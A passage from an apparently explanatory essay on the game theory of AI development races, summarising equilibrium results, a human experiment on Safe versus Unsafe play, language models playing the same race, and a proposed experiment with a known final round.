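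The result weakens if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Suppose they notice after a random delay and the hazard is constant at 0.4. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the average delay is more than five years, because a firm that stops first loses too much ground before its rival follows.

Cooperation also weakens if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above a still higher level of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

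Faster news that a rival has stopped can prolong a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 1 a year and each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, an equilibrium exists in which rational firms stop at once. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

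Doubt about the rival's rationality sustains cooperation in the reputation model of Kreps and his co-authors, but in this race the doubt is about whether the rival is reckless, and it undermines cooperation.

### People in a simplified AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each.

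Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A single round is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual Unsafe gives both players more than mutual Safe. At the end, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

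The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length, if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| **60%** | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| **90%** | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

If these were the only two plans, the players would have no dilemma at 10 per cent and a trust dilemma at 60 and 90 per cent. But a player can also choose Unsafe just once, which wins the race by half a step at little risk against a rival who always plays Safe. The temptation is therefore much stronger than in the table.

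The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. (One caption in the paper reverses this order, but the summary statistics and the regressions both show the order given here.) Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent, but they did not. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk. Once the regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

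The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. Fernández Domingos and Han compare the copying of rivals with tit-for-tat. In a prisoner's dilemma, copying the other player can protect cooperation, but here it also spread unsafe play from one player to the other.

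The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. They chose it less often only in regressions that separated cases by both players' previous moves, and only after both had played Safe. That effect was significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead went with more Unsafe play. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so a player's position partly reflects their earlier choices, and the researchers caution against a causal reading. They had not planned these analyses in advance.

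### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against itself in 30 races. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and which piece of information best predicted a player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices (%) | Best predictor |
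|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17 | Gap in progress |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22 | Rival's last choice |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33 | Level of risk |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54 | None stands out |
| **People** | 56 | Rival's last choice |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73 | Level of risk |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 73 to 83 | Not reported |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83 | Level of risk |

Two models, or a model and the average person, could have similar averages but follow quite different rules. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last choice, which influenced people most, only weakly predicted the model's next choice. Individual people also differed from each other far more than runs of the same model did.

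Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never did when it was 90 per cent, roughly as Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model predicts. They simulated a population in which successful strategies spread, and with their standard settings players chose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk. People's choices, however, hardly changed between the levels.

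Falling behind affected some models but hardly affected others. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84 and 87 per cent. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone who seeks risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, since a model that often chooses Unsafe tends to be in the lead for that reason.

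Such descriptions affected the models' choices much more than the state of the race did. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So in an actual race, the instructions a developer or government gave a model might matter more than any tendency the model showed without them.

The researchers also tested whether a model understood the game. They put 685 questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

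| Task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| **Look up the payoff for one round** | 100 |
| **Recall a rule** | 97 |
| **Work out the final score** | 53 |
| **Reconstruct the current state of the race** | 37 |
| **Update the state after a move** | 22 |
| **Calculate an expected payoff** | 17 |

A model that can recite the rules may therefore be unable to follow the race, let alone reason backwards from its end. Qwen's choices also depended on the story around the game. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described technology companies, but chose it up to a third of the time when the same rules came with a different story. Pham and colleagues report this audit only for Qwen. The seven models in the main comparison are newer and probably more capable, but nobody has shown that they tracked the race correctly, so their choices may reflect mistakes as well as strategy.

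### A race with a known last round

Neither experiment tests unraveling, because players never knew which round was the last. After the fifth round, the race always had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. The high rates of Unsafe play are therefore not evidence that cooperation unraveled from a known end, nor is Claude Sonnet 5's caution evidence that it would stay cautious if it knew which round was the last. The experiments with announced lengths, such as Affonso's ten-round games, did not involve a race.

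Announcing the length of the race would change the incentives. Suppose everyone knows the race will last exactly nine rounds, and two players have both chosen Safe in the first eight. The table shows each player's expected earnings from the whole race, depending on what both choose in round nine.

| Choice in round nine | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe while the rival plays Safe** | 103 | 99 |
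| **Both Safe** | 59 | 59 |
| **Both Unsafe** | 56 | 54 |
| **Safe while the rival plays Unsafe** | 9 | 9 |

The last round is a prisoner's dilemma at both levels of risk. If the players expect each other to choose Unsafe in round nine, round eight is also a prisoner's dilemma. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the four payoffs in round eight are 97, 56, 53 and 10. A known end would therefore give players the incentive that starts the unraveling, although a single round in the middle of the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

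A test would need at least two groups, one told that the race lasts nine rounds and another facing a random end with the same average length, as in Dal Bó's experiment. Each participant should play many races against changing rivals, since Selten and Stoecker's students needed about a dozen games to learn to cooperate. The payoff for mutual Unsafe play should also be cut from 2 points to 0.8, which would make every round a prisoner's dilemma. At present people choose Unsafe more than half the time, so there is little cooperation that could unravel.

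The main measure would be the round in which a player first chooses Unsafe. A rise in Unsafe choices only in the last round or two would support the weak version of the prediction. If the first Unsafe choice came earlier from race to race until it reached round one, that would support the strong version. If the two groups behaved alike, the known end would matter less than the theory implies.

A third group would face a situation closer to that of AI developers, who expect an end but don't know when it will come. These players would learn in advance that the chance of another round falls from 90 per cent to 80, then 70, and so on. In a further version, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings and not only the winner's, as a disaster does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Language models could play all these versions if each model first passed an audit like Qwen's and could remember its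 earlier races.
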